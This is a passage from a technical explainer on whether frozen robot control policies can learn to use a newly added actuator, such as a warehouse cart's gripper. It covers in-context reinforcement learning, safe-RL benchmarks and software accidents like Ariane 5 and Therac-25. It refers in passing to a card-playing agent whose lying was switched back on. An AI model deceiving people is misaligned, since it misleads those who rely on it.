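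The network trained on all 817 bodies also walked on two real robots it had not trained on. When the researchers restricted the movement of one rear knee on the four-legged robot, it walked with a stable limp. The simulated robots had different joint limits, so a restricted knee was within the range the network had trained on.

Training a policy on many different robots doesn't guarantee that it will control another one well. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained walking policies on about 100,000 generated robots and tested them in simulations of ten real robots. They scored each policy from 0 to 1 by how far it moved the robot toward a goal. A policy with a standard short-memory network averaged 0.37, and only 0.08 on the H1 humanoid. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. The LocoFormer policy, which has a much longer memory, averaged 0.96 with frozen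 weights.

The policy's first reactions to severe changes were still poor. A walking four-legged robot tipped forward when the researchers locked one of its knees, and it stepped in place after they cut off its lower legs. A two-legged version with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt. The policy recovered in each case by using its memory of recent movements, which the next section covers. A cart without such a memory would repeat its first reaction.

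### Arrangements that protect the old skill

Some policies keep working on a changed body because a separate program handles the change. For example, *UMI on Legs* (2024) reports that a UMI policy from a fixed arm succeeded in 80% to 85% of attempts when moved unchanged to a four-legged robot, depending on how the robot tracked its position.

The new leg motors didn't disturb the old skill, because the policy didn't command them. It still output only the gripper's path, and a separate controller, trained for this robot, moved the 18 powered joints of the legs and arm to keep the gripper on that path. The new arm had a shorter reach than the one the policy was trained for, so the controller leaned the body to reach further.

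This division has limits. *SEEC* (2025), which pairs a walking controller with a separate arm controller on a humanoid, states two assumptions: the arms are light enough that moving them hardly affects the body, and the walking controller is robust enough to keep the robot balanced when they move. The cart's engineers could check whether both hold for the gripper, whose load may be heavy compared with the cart.

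In *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024), a single policy controls the whole body of an H1 humanoid, including its arms. The researchers let a human operator override the arm commands, which had never happened in training, and the robot kept its balance while the operator waved its arms around. They tested this because earlier work had found that such overrides seriously disrupt walking. The demonstration didn't include a count of falls, but it shows that a policy can be robust to movements it doesn't control.

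How engineers disable an unused actuator also matters. *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs that a humanoid may be less stable when its arms swing passively than when they are held still. A policy that actively used the arms to balance succeeded about 23% more often than one with fixed arms. On the cart, a loose gripper that swings on every turn could cause more trouble than one that a motor holds still, though both are unused.

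Engineers can also hide the change from the policy. *Cloak* (2026) does this for policies that take camera images and written instructions. It uses the robot's known shape to find the parts of the image that show the robot's hand and makes the network ignore them, so that a policy trained with one hand can work with another. For the cart, this could keep the driving network's input close to its training data. But a box's weight would still affect the cart, and the box would still block the view behind it.

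### Unused outputs in policies shared between robots

*Qwen-VLA* (2026), a model that controls many types of robot from images and written instructions, pads shorter lists of commands with zeros to match the length of the longest. *Qwen-VLA* compares this with giving every robot its own input and output layers, and uses padding by default because it needs the fewest weights.

The commands a padded output sends to a newly connected motor depend on whether training scored the padding. If it did, the network would have learned to output zero there, and the new motor would receive roughly zero, at least in familiar situations. But *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) and *Riemann-1.0* (2026) both leave the padding out of the training score, so training never pushes a padded output toward any particular value. A slot that every robot in training left empty would behave like the untrained outputs described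 earlier and could send a new motor arbitrary commands.

Other robots may have used the same slot for something else. *Riemann-1.0* puts each robot's commands in an order specific to that robot before padding them, so the eighth slot could be a gripper on one robot and an elbow on another. A gripper added to a robot with seven commands and connected to the eighth slot might then receive commands suited to an elbow. *Meituan-Robotics-0* avoids this by converting every robot's commands to the same format, with ten numbers for each of up to two hands. The policy would then at least have learned to use the second set of ten for a hand, provided that some robots in training had two.

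Using an empty slot could also disturb the commands that already work. *Riemann-1.0* produces commands by starting from random noise and refining it, so the whole list of commands, including the empty slots, is also an input to the network. It holds the empty slots at zero throughout, including in the starting noise. An input that is always zero provides no signal for training the weights attached to it. If engineers later activated a slot that no robot had ever used, its noise would pass through those untrained weights into the layers that compute all the other commands. The old motors could then receive worse commands even before the new one moved.

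Adding outputs can make a policy worse at controlling unfamiliar robots, even when it trains with those outputs from the start. Lin and colleagues trained versions of their walking policy with 12 outputs for the legs, 15 for the legs and waist, and 32 for the whole body. The average score on unfamiliar robots was 0.58 with 12 outputs, 0.46 with 15 and 0.56 with 32. On one of these robots, Adam, the score fell from 0.85 with only the legs to 0.08 when the policy also controlled the waist. The researchers suggest that the extra commands made learning harder and that the reward gave too little guidance for the upper-body joints.

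## Can a policy with frozen weights still learn to use the actuator?

Some frozen policies can learn to use the actuator, because their commands depend on more than the current input. The cart's policy can't, because it has no memory. If it closes the gripper with a probability of 0.24% in some aisle today, that probability will be the same after a thousand closings, whether they were useful or harmful.

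A policy with memory also receives information about its own past. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can take hundreds or thousands of past steps in its input, which is called its context. Either kind could close the gripper, receive the result as input, and then close it more often or less often depending on that result, with the same weights.

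Researchers call learning with frozen weights in-context reinforcement learning. Run and Ding's *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines it as a model with fixed weights using its history of interaction to work out the task and choose better actions later. Memory alone doesn't meet this definition. Guan and colleagues' humanoid needed its memory to stay upright, but their tests gave no evidence that it could have learned to use a new joint.

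### Training that makes experiments pay off

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave an early method for producing this ability. A program repeatedly generates a random problem and lets a recurrent network attempt it for several episodes. At each step, the network receives the usual observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and whether the episode ended. Its memory carries over between episodes but is cleared before each new problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a problem.

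Training can teach a policy with memory to experiment. Suppose every training warehouse has an unfamiliar button, and the cart makes 20 decisions in each warehouse. Each press adds a point in half of the warehouses and subtracts a point in the other half. A policy without memory that always presses scores 20 or −20, for an average of 0. A policy with memory can press once and continue only if that press added a point. It scores 20 in the good warehouses and −1 in the bad ones, for an average of 9.5, so training favors weights that make the policy try the button and act on the result.

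Training in this example would not always teach the policy to experiment. If the button is good in a fraction p of warehouses, trying it once earns 20p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 1/21 (about 5%). A policy trained where unfamiliar buttons almost always did harm would learn to leave them alone, even if it had memory. If the button were good everywhere, the policy would learn to press it and would not need its memory.

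Duan and colleagues tested their networks on slot-machine problems, in which each arm pays out with its own unknown probability. With 10 pulls and five arms, the network collected 6.7 points on average, compared with 5.0 for random pulls and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal, human-designed method for such problems. With 500 pulls and 50 arms, the network collected 439 points and the Gittins index 464. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the slow training, not the memory, limited its score.

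These networks had one output per arm. They could learn which arms gave high rewards, but they had no output for an arm added later. A cart trained this way could learn to use its gripper only through an existing output, preferably one whose effect had varied across training warehouses.

### Robots that adjust to a changed body

OpenAI applied the recipe to a robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), training a policy with memory in simulations that randomly varied properties such as gravity and cube size, over ranges that widened as the policy improved. The researchers then timed each flip as the frozen policy flipped the cube 50 times in each of 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the later ones, which averaged about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the flips slowed and then sped up again.

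The researchers also disabled a random joint after the tenth flip. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but it stayed slightly above the rate in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. They suggest that the memory may have locked in information about the working hand, or that the policy had more experience with the broken joint in the other trials. Even in those trials, the policy did worse than with every joint working.

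The researchers trained a small separate network to read the policy's memory. In related policies that turned a block, this network correctly classified the block as larger or smaller than average 68% of the time after the least varied training and 83% after the most varied, compared with 50% for guessing. The policies with more varied training had also trained for longer, so variety may not explain the whole difference. For the cube, the memory held much more about size than about mass, which probably mattered less for success. The memory might likewise hold little about an actuator that hardly affects the cart's reward.

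Unlike the hand, which lost an actuator, the cart gains one. LocoFormer, a walking policy by Liu and colleagues, was tested on both changes. Its training also let each robot make several attempts without clearing the policy's memory. The researchers locked the wheels of a robot that was rolling on wheeled legs, and the policy switched to walking. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling. So a frozen policy began using an actuator that became available while it was running, though it had already learned to use wheels on other robots in training.

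The adjustments took anywhere from seconds to several attempts. The four-legged robot with a locked knee could walk again after two or three seconds, and the one with its lower legs cut off needed seven or eight. The two-legged robot without ankle motors walked stably on its third attempt. The policy's memory had to span these periods, and LocoFormer's memory can carry information for up to about 18 seconds. A version limited to 64 steps, a little over a second, received a description of each robot's body but still averaged 0.78 on the ten unfamiliar robots, compared with LocoFormer's 0.96.

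### Actions the policy never trained with

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on new actions. It builds on Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict the next action in logs of another program's learning, from its first attempts to its final skill. The transformer thereby learns to improve over time in the same way.

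Algorithm Distillation gives a policy a memory, but the policy still has a fixed set of outputs, one per action. In a grid world with a hidden goal, the trained model found new goals well. It did worse when the researchers shuffled which action each output produced or replaced the actions with new ones, and it couldn't accept a larger set of actions at all. Adding shuffled actions to the training data did not fix the problem.

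The researchers' own model, Headless-AD, replaces the fixed outputs:

- Each action gets a list of random numbers as its label, and the labels change at every training step. They carry no information about what the actions do, so the model can find that out only from its history.
- The model receives the labels of all available actions at the start of its input.
- Instead of one logit per action, the model outputs a list of numbers. The software compares this list with each label and favors the action whose label matches best.

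Headless-AD handles a new action by adding one more random label. Unlike Jain and colleagues' policy, it needs no description of what the action does, but it has to try the action to find out.

In the grid world, each action was a sequence of three moves, such as up, up, left, which gives 125 possible actions. The model trained with 50 of them. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on the same 50, on a shuffled version, on 50 and then 75 unseen actions, and on all 125. It reached the goal about 87% of the time on average, with little difference between the sets. In slot-machine problems, a model that had trained on at most 20 arms matched Thompson sampling, the standard algorithm it had learned from, when given 50 arms.

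Removing the list of available labels lowered the score on 50 arms from 1.02 to 0.55, on a scale where random pulling scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1. A model trained to copy the label exactly, instead of favoring the best match, tried only 2.4 arms on average and settled for whatever reward they gave.

In the grid world, Headless-AD tried about 57 of the 70 actions that the five sets contained on average. A cart with this kind of policy would be more likely to use its gripper than one with an ordinary policy, because it learns what a command does by sending it. Sinii and colleagues warn that the model may perform harmful actions before it learns that they are inappropriate.

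The new actions in the grid world were also easier to learn than a gripper would be, because they combined the same five basic moves as the old ones. Many sequences end on the same square, so some "unseen" actions duplicated familiar ones. To check the effect of these duplicates, the researchers trained the model on actions that moved the agent zero, one or three squares and tested it on actions that moved the agent two. The model did slightly worse but stayed far above chance. No test included an action with a wholly new kind of effect. The set of actions also stayed the same throughout each test, so the results apply to a cart that starts with an empty memory and a gripper already in its list of actions, not to one that receives a gripper mid-run.

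### Larger models and real robots

Later work has scaled up in-context learning, but mostly for new tasks rather than new actions. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, trained one transformer on 209 tasks, from controlling robot hands to heating and cooling buildings. They froze the model and gave it recordings of an expert performing tasks that were not in its training set. In four of the ten domains, it reached 78% to 102% of the expert's score. But the model has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share an observation and action format. Adding a motor to a machine would create a new format, for which the model would have no output layer.

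In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a transformer with frozen weights similarly works on new problems only if the list of numbers that describes each situation and action has the same length as in training. After training only on random problems, it solved a small grid with a cliff in every episode, and its routes were on average 0.06 steps longer than the best possible.

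In *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) tested a policy on real robot arms with different controllers, the software that turns a policy's commands into motor forces. The same command can produce a gentle push under one controller and a hard shove under another. Before each attempt, the policy received recordings of commands and the movements that followed under the current controller. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with types of controller it had never trained with, and in 52% with unfamiliar stiffness settings. The policy had learned from human demonstrations, not from reward.

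When the training data showed each task under only one controller, recordings of the arm doing a real task gave a success rate 23 percentage points higher than recordings of task-neutral movement. Some strategies depend on the controller. To insert a USB plug, a person using a soft controller presses it against the port and feels around for the opening, but doing the same with a stiff controller would jam the plug. For the cart, closing the gripper on a box would probably provide much more useful information than opening and closing it in empty air.

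Memory matters most when the same command can have opposite effects. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) studies actuators whose direction is sometimes reversed. A policy without memory can't tell which case it is in, so any command it sends will be wrong in one of them. A policy that inferred the current case from experience did 58.1% better on cases held out of training than a policy that had only trained on varied cases.

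### When adaptation fails

An adaptive policy needs time to experiment. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes a plan to use Sinii and colleagues' approach for a robot that explores unknown areas. The plan was dropped because every action changed which actions were available next, so the model would never have had a stable set to try out.

The policy also has to try the new command often enough that its memory still holds earlier attempts. Suppose a cart's memory covers its last 100 decisions and the cart closes the gripper with a probability of 0.24% at each. The chance that the memory contains even one closing is only about 21%, so most of the time the policy would have no evidence about the gripper. A greedy version might never close the gripper, and would then have nothing to learn from.

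Outdated evidence can be worse for a policy than no evidence. Run and Ding point out that after the environment changes, a policy's history may describe conditions that no longer hold. If "close gripper" was a spare output that had no effect for months, the cart's memory contains only evidence that the command is useless. Once someone connects a gripper, that evidence is wrong, and the policy may need either many new attempts to outweigh it or a cleared memory.

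Some policies learn to use their memory badly. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot model that is given a window of its recent observations and actions so that it can adapt without retraining. The paper warns that a model with this kind of memory can end up copying its most recent actions. A cart with this fault might keep closing its gripper because it had just closed it, whatever the result.

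### Agents that plan

Some agents also use a planner, which uses a model of the world to predict the results of different sequences of actions and then carries out the best one. If the model is a simulator that engineers maintain, they can add the gripper to it, and the planner can use the gripper immediately without any change to a network's weights.

Suppose a box blocks the cart's aisle. The cart can reach the shelf in 30 steps by driving around the box, or in 12 by gripping it and moving it aside. With a discount factor of 0.95, the one-point reward for reaching the shelf is discounted to 0.95³⁰ = 0.21 if the cart drives around and 0.95¹² = 0.54 if it moves the box, so the planner uses the gripper. It would do the same if the box contained something fragile, unless the simulator or the reward took account of that.

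If the engineers don't update the simulator, the planner never considers using the gripper. If the simulator includes the gripper command but treats it as a no-op, the planner predicts that using it would waste a step and avoids it. A learned model may have an untrained input for the command, which would make its predictions for that command arbitrary. Because the planner picks the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, it will tend to use the gripper when the model overestimates the reward for doing so.

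Planners can also update the model themselves. The agent in *Twin* (2026) plays video games with unexplained controls. It writes a simulator as a computer program and revises it until the program reproduces every result observed so far. *Schema* (2026) takes a related approach with language models on the same games, ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has up to seven actions and must discover what they do. It cleared all 25 public games, and with Anthropic's Fable 5 model it needed 57% as many actions as people did. The language model stays the same while the program changes during play. Language-model agents given a new tool usually have an easier job because the tool comes with a written description.

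### How to test whether a frozen policy adapts

A developer should first check whether the policy carries any information from one decision to the next, because a policy that carries none cannot adapt. If the policy does carry information, the following test can show whether it uses that information to learn about a new actuator. The developer should run the test in a simulator or a fenced-off area.

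1. Make the gripper's effect vary. In half of the runs, closing it on a box clears the aisle, and in the other half it stalls the wheels for five seconds. Nothing in the camera image should show which half the cart is in.
2. Force the gripper to close a few times early in each run, and enter these closings into the policy's memory as if it had chosen them. Otherwise a policy that rarely closes the gripper could look unable to learn.
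3. After each attempt, return the cart to the same starting point but keep its memory.
4. Late in the run, compare how often the policy closes the gripper in the two halves. A policy that adapts should close it more often where it helps.
5. Repeat the test, but erase the memory at each return to the starting point. The difference should disappear.

The third and fifth steps prevent a false positive, because a policy can appear to learn when the current image reveals the answer. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (*When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, 2026) measured this effect in a grid world with a hidden wind. Knowing the wind's direction barely helped predict the next step, because the agent's position already reflected where the wind had pushed it. When they moved the agent to a random position every two steps, knowing the wind helped about nine times as much. They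 measured only predictions, and their agents moved at random, but the current image could also reveal the answer for a cart whose wheels are already stuck.

The number of runs matters too. Suppose the policy ends up closing the gripper at 20% of opportunities where doing so helps and 5% where it hurts. If the developer records one late opportunity per run, 100 runs of each kind give this 15-point difference a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error is about 10 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

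A success shows that the tested policy can learn to use the actuator, but a failure rules this out only for the effects and run length tested. LocoFormer sometimes needed several attempts, and the robot hand with a broken joint was still improving after dozens of flips, so the developer should make each run at least as long as the policy's memory. A second version of the test without forced closings would show whether the policy discovers the gripper on its own.

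How much a developer can infer from frozen weights depends on whether the policy adapts. Freezing a policy without memory fixes its probability of closing the gripper in each situation, though not necessarily at zero. A policy that adapts can change that probability as it runs. The cart could go from almost never closing its gripper to closing it in every aisle within minutes, with no change in its weights. Clearing the memory would undo the change, but the policy could learn it again in the next run.

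## How much harm can untrained commands do?

A cart that closes its gripper on empty air does no harm, but the same stray command would flood an aisle if the warehouse had wired a sprinkler valve to that output. Some harm takes only one wrong command, such as opening a valve, deleting a file or placing an order. Untrained outputs are much more likely to cause this kind of harm than harm that takes a long series of correct commands, such as finding a box, gripping it, carrying it to a ledge and letting go, though the difference is smaller than it looks.

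### One command or ten

Suppose some harmful result needs ten particular commands in a row, and a policy picks each command at random from five. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences, so any ten commands have about a one in ten million chance of being the harmful sequence. A cart that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, which gives it about a 3% chance of producing the sequence during the shift. On average, it would take about 11 days of nonstop operation to produce it.

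Suppose a single command is enough to cause harm, and the cart sends it with a probability of 0.24% per decision, as it would for a newly added output with zero weights in a clear aisle. A cart that samples its actions first sends the command after 42 seconds on average and sends it about 690 times in a shift, so harm during the shift is practically certain.

The one-in-ten-million figure holds only if a wrong command undoes the progress so far, as on a combination lock. If progress lasts, the policy only has to send the ten commands in the right order, with any number of others in between. Each of the ten takes five decisions on average to come up, so all ten take about 50 decisions, or five seconds.

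A trained skill can also supply most of the commands in a long series. Dragging a box through the warehouse takes hundreds of correct commands, because the cart has to find the shelf, line up with it and drive away again. The cart learned all of these in training except "close gripper". If it waits at each shelf for two seconds with a box within reach, it has about a 4.7% chance of closing the gripper during the wait. With 200 orders in a shift, it would drag off a box about nine times. The number to estimate is therefore how many untrained commands the harm needs.

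### What unskilled agents damage in simulations

Safe reinforcement learning measures harm with a cost, a number that the simulator reports separately from the reward. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) includes six such tasks built on the video game Doom, and two of them show the difference between harm that takes one command and harm that takes many. In Collateral Damage, the agent stands still with a rocket launcher, can only fire, turn left or turn right, and incurs a cost when it hurts neutral characters. In Armament Burden, the agent incurs a cost when it has walked around and picked up more weapons than it can carry. An agent that presses buttons at random would rarely overload itself, but it would fire rockets from the start. Tomilin and colleagues expect random firing to hit hostile targets by chance, and it can presumably hit neutral ones too.

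In the most widely used tests, a simulated robot moves through a cluttered space. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, where a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each step on which it does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a fragile vase, usually adds 1 to a count of safety violations. The researchers set the limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode.

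Unskilled agents often break such limits. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 20. Agents trained with three standard methods, two of them designed to respect the limit, violated it repeatedly, especially early in training. Ray and colleagues point out that with many standard methods, agents have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

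The designers of a simulation also decide how much harm a random agent can do in it. Safety Gym's four-legged robot, for example, has a body and motors chosen so that random commands should not make it fall over. Real machines are not guaranteed to be safe under random commands.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) measured damage differently in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their agent moves around a grid and adds or removes dots, which then survive, die or multiply by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation. In one task the agent has to build patterns of dots, and in another it has to remove them. Green patterns on the same board don't affect its reward. The researchers score side effects by comparing these green patterns with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

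Early in training, side effects fell to 30% to 50% below the untrained agent's level as the agent learned to concentrate on its task. Further training made the agent more efficient but no safer. Much of the remaining damage came from the agent taking the quickest route through a fragile pattern, because the reward did not discourage this.

SafeLife also shows that destroying takes less skill than building. Wainwright and Eckersley note that a completely random agent can finish the removal task given enough time. They make no such claim about the building task, which was significantly harder even for agents in training.

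An agent needs skill to cause some kinds of harm. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, includes tasks in which a walking or running robot has to stay below a speed limit. *OmniSafe* (2023) trained four kinds of robot on these tasks with four algorithms that ignore the limit. Their average cost, which measures speeding, ranged from 448 to 960 per episode, against an allowed 25. An untrained robot would score close to zero because it can't run fast enough to break the speed limit.

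An untrained agent's commands are all arbitrary, but the cart would still drive competently and only its gripper commands would be arbitrary. These tests therefore overstate how often the cart would bump into things, but they leave out the boxes it would drag away because it drives so well.

The scoring also hides rare, serious events. A cart that closes its gripper on 0.24% of steps does so about 2.4 times in 1,000 steps. If each closing has a cost of 1, the cart stays well below Safety Gym's limit of 25. A policy that opened a chemical valve twice per episode would also stay well below it, because by default opening the valve would have the same cost as brushing against a vase. The costs in *HASARD* rise with severity, for example with the height of a fall, which makes them a better basis for judging an actuator.

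Averages can also mislead. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) ran one trained policy per task for 40 episodes. In the navigation tasks, the four worst episodes accumulated violations through much of the run rather than in a single burst. A gripper that has closed on a box could produce the same pattern, because dragging the box would add damage at every step.

### Wear on real machines

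Random commands can also damage the machine. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried to train a real robot neck moved by four motor-driven tendons. They began with the usual method, which adds fresh random noise to every command, but had to stop early because the rapid changes in the commands were damaging the tendons, and friction against the bearings would have broken them.

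This happened even though the researchers had limited the forces. Each command could change the pull on a tendon by at most 5 newtons, and the software kept the total between 10 and 40 newtons. But the policy sent 30 commands a second, and the damage came from the constant changes in force, not from any single large pull. A force limit on the cart's gripper would therefore not protect its motor or gears from wear.

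Raffin and colleagues use a score for jerky commands as a stand-in for wear:

C = 100 × the average of ((a(t+1) − a(t)) / Δ_max)²

Here a(t) is the command at step t and Δ_max is the largest possible change between two commands. A constant command scores 0, and one that jumps from one limit to the other at every step scores 100. In four simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained with the usual noise scored between 3.6 and 5.1, and those trained with no added noise scored between 1.8 and 2.6.

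The same formula gives the untrained gripper motor a score of about 26 if its output is new, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the software clips its commands to the range −1 to 1. The score is about 47 if the output was present in training but unconnected, and its standard deviation has grown to 10. Both scores are at least five times the worst score among the four simulated tasks, though the comparison is rough because those scores average over all of a robot's motors. Without the noise, the gripper would receive an almost constant command and suffer little wear.

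The researchers' method makes the noise depend on the robot's situation and redraws it only every few steps, so the commands change smoothly. The neck trained with this method on the real robot for two hours without the damage. Engineers can get a similar effect on a frozen policy by filtering out fast changes before they reach the motor, but a filter doesn't prevent slow mistakes, such as a gripper closing smoothly on the wrong box.

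### Four accidents with fixed software

The most serious known harm of a related kind comes from ordinary programs rather than learned policies. In each of the four cases below, engineers had changed the hardware around the program, its authority or the commands that could reach it.

On June 4, 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the units that measure the rocket's orientation and motion. Engineers had reused these units from the older Ariane 4, with almost the same software. One calculation was useful only before liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, as Ariane 4 had required.

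Ariane 5 was a new rocket that reused a calculation from Ariane 4. It built up sideways speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and one number in the calculation grew too large for its 16 bits of memory. The error shut down the backup unit and then the main one. The main unit sent out a diagnostic message, which the flight computer treated as real flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket turned too sharply into the airflow, and the forces tore it apart. The accident destroyed the rocket and its four satellites but injured nobody. No one had tested the units with Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

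The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no agency officially investigated the accidents, so their account rests on publicly available documents.

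The manufacturer of the Therac-25 had reused software routines from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator corrected the treatment type on the screen so quickly that the machine fired a beam at the wrong strength for its setup. The patients received around a hundred times the intended dose in about a second. *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20 had the same software error but also had hardware interlocks, physical safety devices that cut the beam regardless of the software. The Therac-25 left these out and relied on software, so the same error could deliver an overdose.

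The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and a new program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. For each activation, MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the nose and the airflow.

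The tail, its motor and the pilots' emergency checklist came from earlier 737s, so the new part was the program, MCAS, rather than the actuator. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots pulled it back up, until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Indonesia's accident investigators said the contributing causes included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond.

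On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight had updated the program that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician had not copied the new code to one of eight servers. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update had given a new meaning to the setting that once switched this function on, so when orders for a new trading program arrived with the setting on, that server ran the old function.

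The old function split each order into many small ones and had originally relied on a counter to stop. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest the old function. As a result, the system made over 4 million trades while processing 212 small orders, about 19,000 per order. This is the closest of the four cases to reconnecting a dormant output, but unlike an untrained output, the old function performed its intended task well. In that respect it is more like the card-playing agent whose lying was switched back on than like the cart.

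These accidents show that fixed software with no goal of doing harm can work for years and then do great harm when people change what it is connected to. In each one, the program followed its code. Leveson and Turner add that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions nobody planned for, not from coding errors. A gripper added to a cart that was trained without one is such a condition.

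The accidents can't show how often reused software causes disasters, because investigators write reports about disasters and nobody counts the many times the software worked well or failed harmlessly. They also can't show how likely a neural network is to send a dangerous command, because these programs followed rules that people wrote and could read afterward. Estimating that likelihood requires tests of the network itself.

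No published accident report appears to describe a learned policy that harmed someone through an actuator added after training. By contrast, one of the best-documented deaths involving a system with learned parts happened partly because people had taken away the system's access to the brakes. In March 2018, an Uber test car that used machine learning to classify objects struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. According to US safety investigators, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove, and that software was designed to wait a second before reacting to an emergency.

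### What sets the size of the harm

The damage a motor can do is limited by its energy. A gripper that squeezes with 100 newtons over 5 centimeters delivers 5 joules, while a 200-kilogram cart moving at 1.5 meters per second carries 225. The gripper may therefore do the most harm by affecting how the cart moves, for example by making it drag a box or preventing it from turning properly. Software commands have no such physical limit. Knight's potential losses depended on how much the firm allowed its program to trade, and the SEC (2013) fined the company $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards on its access to the market.

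A limit helps only if it works when the policy's software fails. The Therac-20's interlocks kept working when its software failed. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If the cart's driving computer also enforces the gripper's force limit, one fault in that computer could disable both the driving and the force limit.

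**Reversibility.** Whether a mistake lasts depends on the commands available to undo it. If the cart has only a "close gripper" command, the gripper closes after about 42 seconds on average and stays closed. If the engineers add an "open gripper" command with the same 0.24% probability per step, the gripper stays closed for about 42 seconds at a time on average, long enough to drag a box more than 60 meters at 1.5 meters per second. It is closed half of the time, although the cart sends gripper commands on fewer than one step in 200. Valves and switches behave the same way because they also stay where the last command left them.

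Some commands are easy to reverse even when their effects are not. In *Design and implementation of an environment*, which describes a simulated power grid, Lerousseau (2021) explains that operators can switch off a power line cheaply, but each lost line lowers the grid's capacity. A line that carries too much current can heat up until it melts, and replacing a melted high-voltage line takes several weeks and can cost millions of euros. Real grids prevent this by automatically disconnecting overloaded lines, which moves their current onto the others. One wrong switch can therefore start a chain of failures that switching the line back on won't repair.

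A person supervising a machine can limit the harm only by noticing a problem and acting before the damage is done. The Therac-25 patients received their overdoses in about a second, and Ariane 5 broke up about three seconds after its inertial reference units failed, so no operator could have stepped in.

Even a slower system can be too fast for people who don't understand what it is doing. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second and lost about $10 million a minute, and its staff needed 45 minutes to stop the losses. They made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Before the market opened, an automatic system had sent staff 97 emails about the faulty function, but nobody acted on them. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to MCAS within a few seconds, although one of its own test pilots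 had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

The cart makes ten decisions in the second or so that a person needs to react. A supervisor with a stop button could keep the cart from dragging a box across the warehouse but could not prevent the gripper's first squeeze. How much harm that squeeze does depends on whether the gripper is holding a cardboard box or someone's hand.

An actuator's default command, which it follows when the policy sends it nothing useful, can be unsafe, though engineers often assume otherwise. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compared control programs on a simulated power grid in which demand and faults keep changing. The grid lasted a median of 229 steps before failing under a program that never acted, 1,014 under a simple greedy program, and 1,232 under a stronger program called TopoAgent. Acting badly can be even worse than not acting.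 The scoring system gives 0 for doing nothing and as little as −100 to programs that do worse than that.

What a component does by default when it fails also matters. When a calculation failed on Ariane 5, the two inertial reference units shut themselves down. Their designers had mainly planned for random hardware faults, where switching to a healthy backup solves the problem. But both units ran the same software, so the backup failed too, and shutting down was disastrous. The Inquiry Board concluded that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation instead.

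Wainwright and Eckersley give an example of the same mistake. If a driving agent measures its side effects against a world in which it stops acting, taking its hands off the wheel may count as the least disruptive choice. For the cart, the right default changes from moment to moment. Opening an empty gripper is harmless, but if the cart is holding a heavy box over a ramp, opening it would send the box sliding down, whereas keeping it closed would only block the way.

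## Does being unable to use an actuator count as safety?

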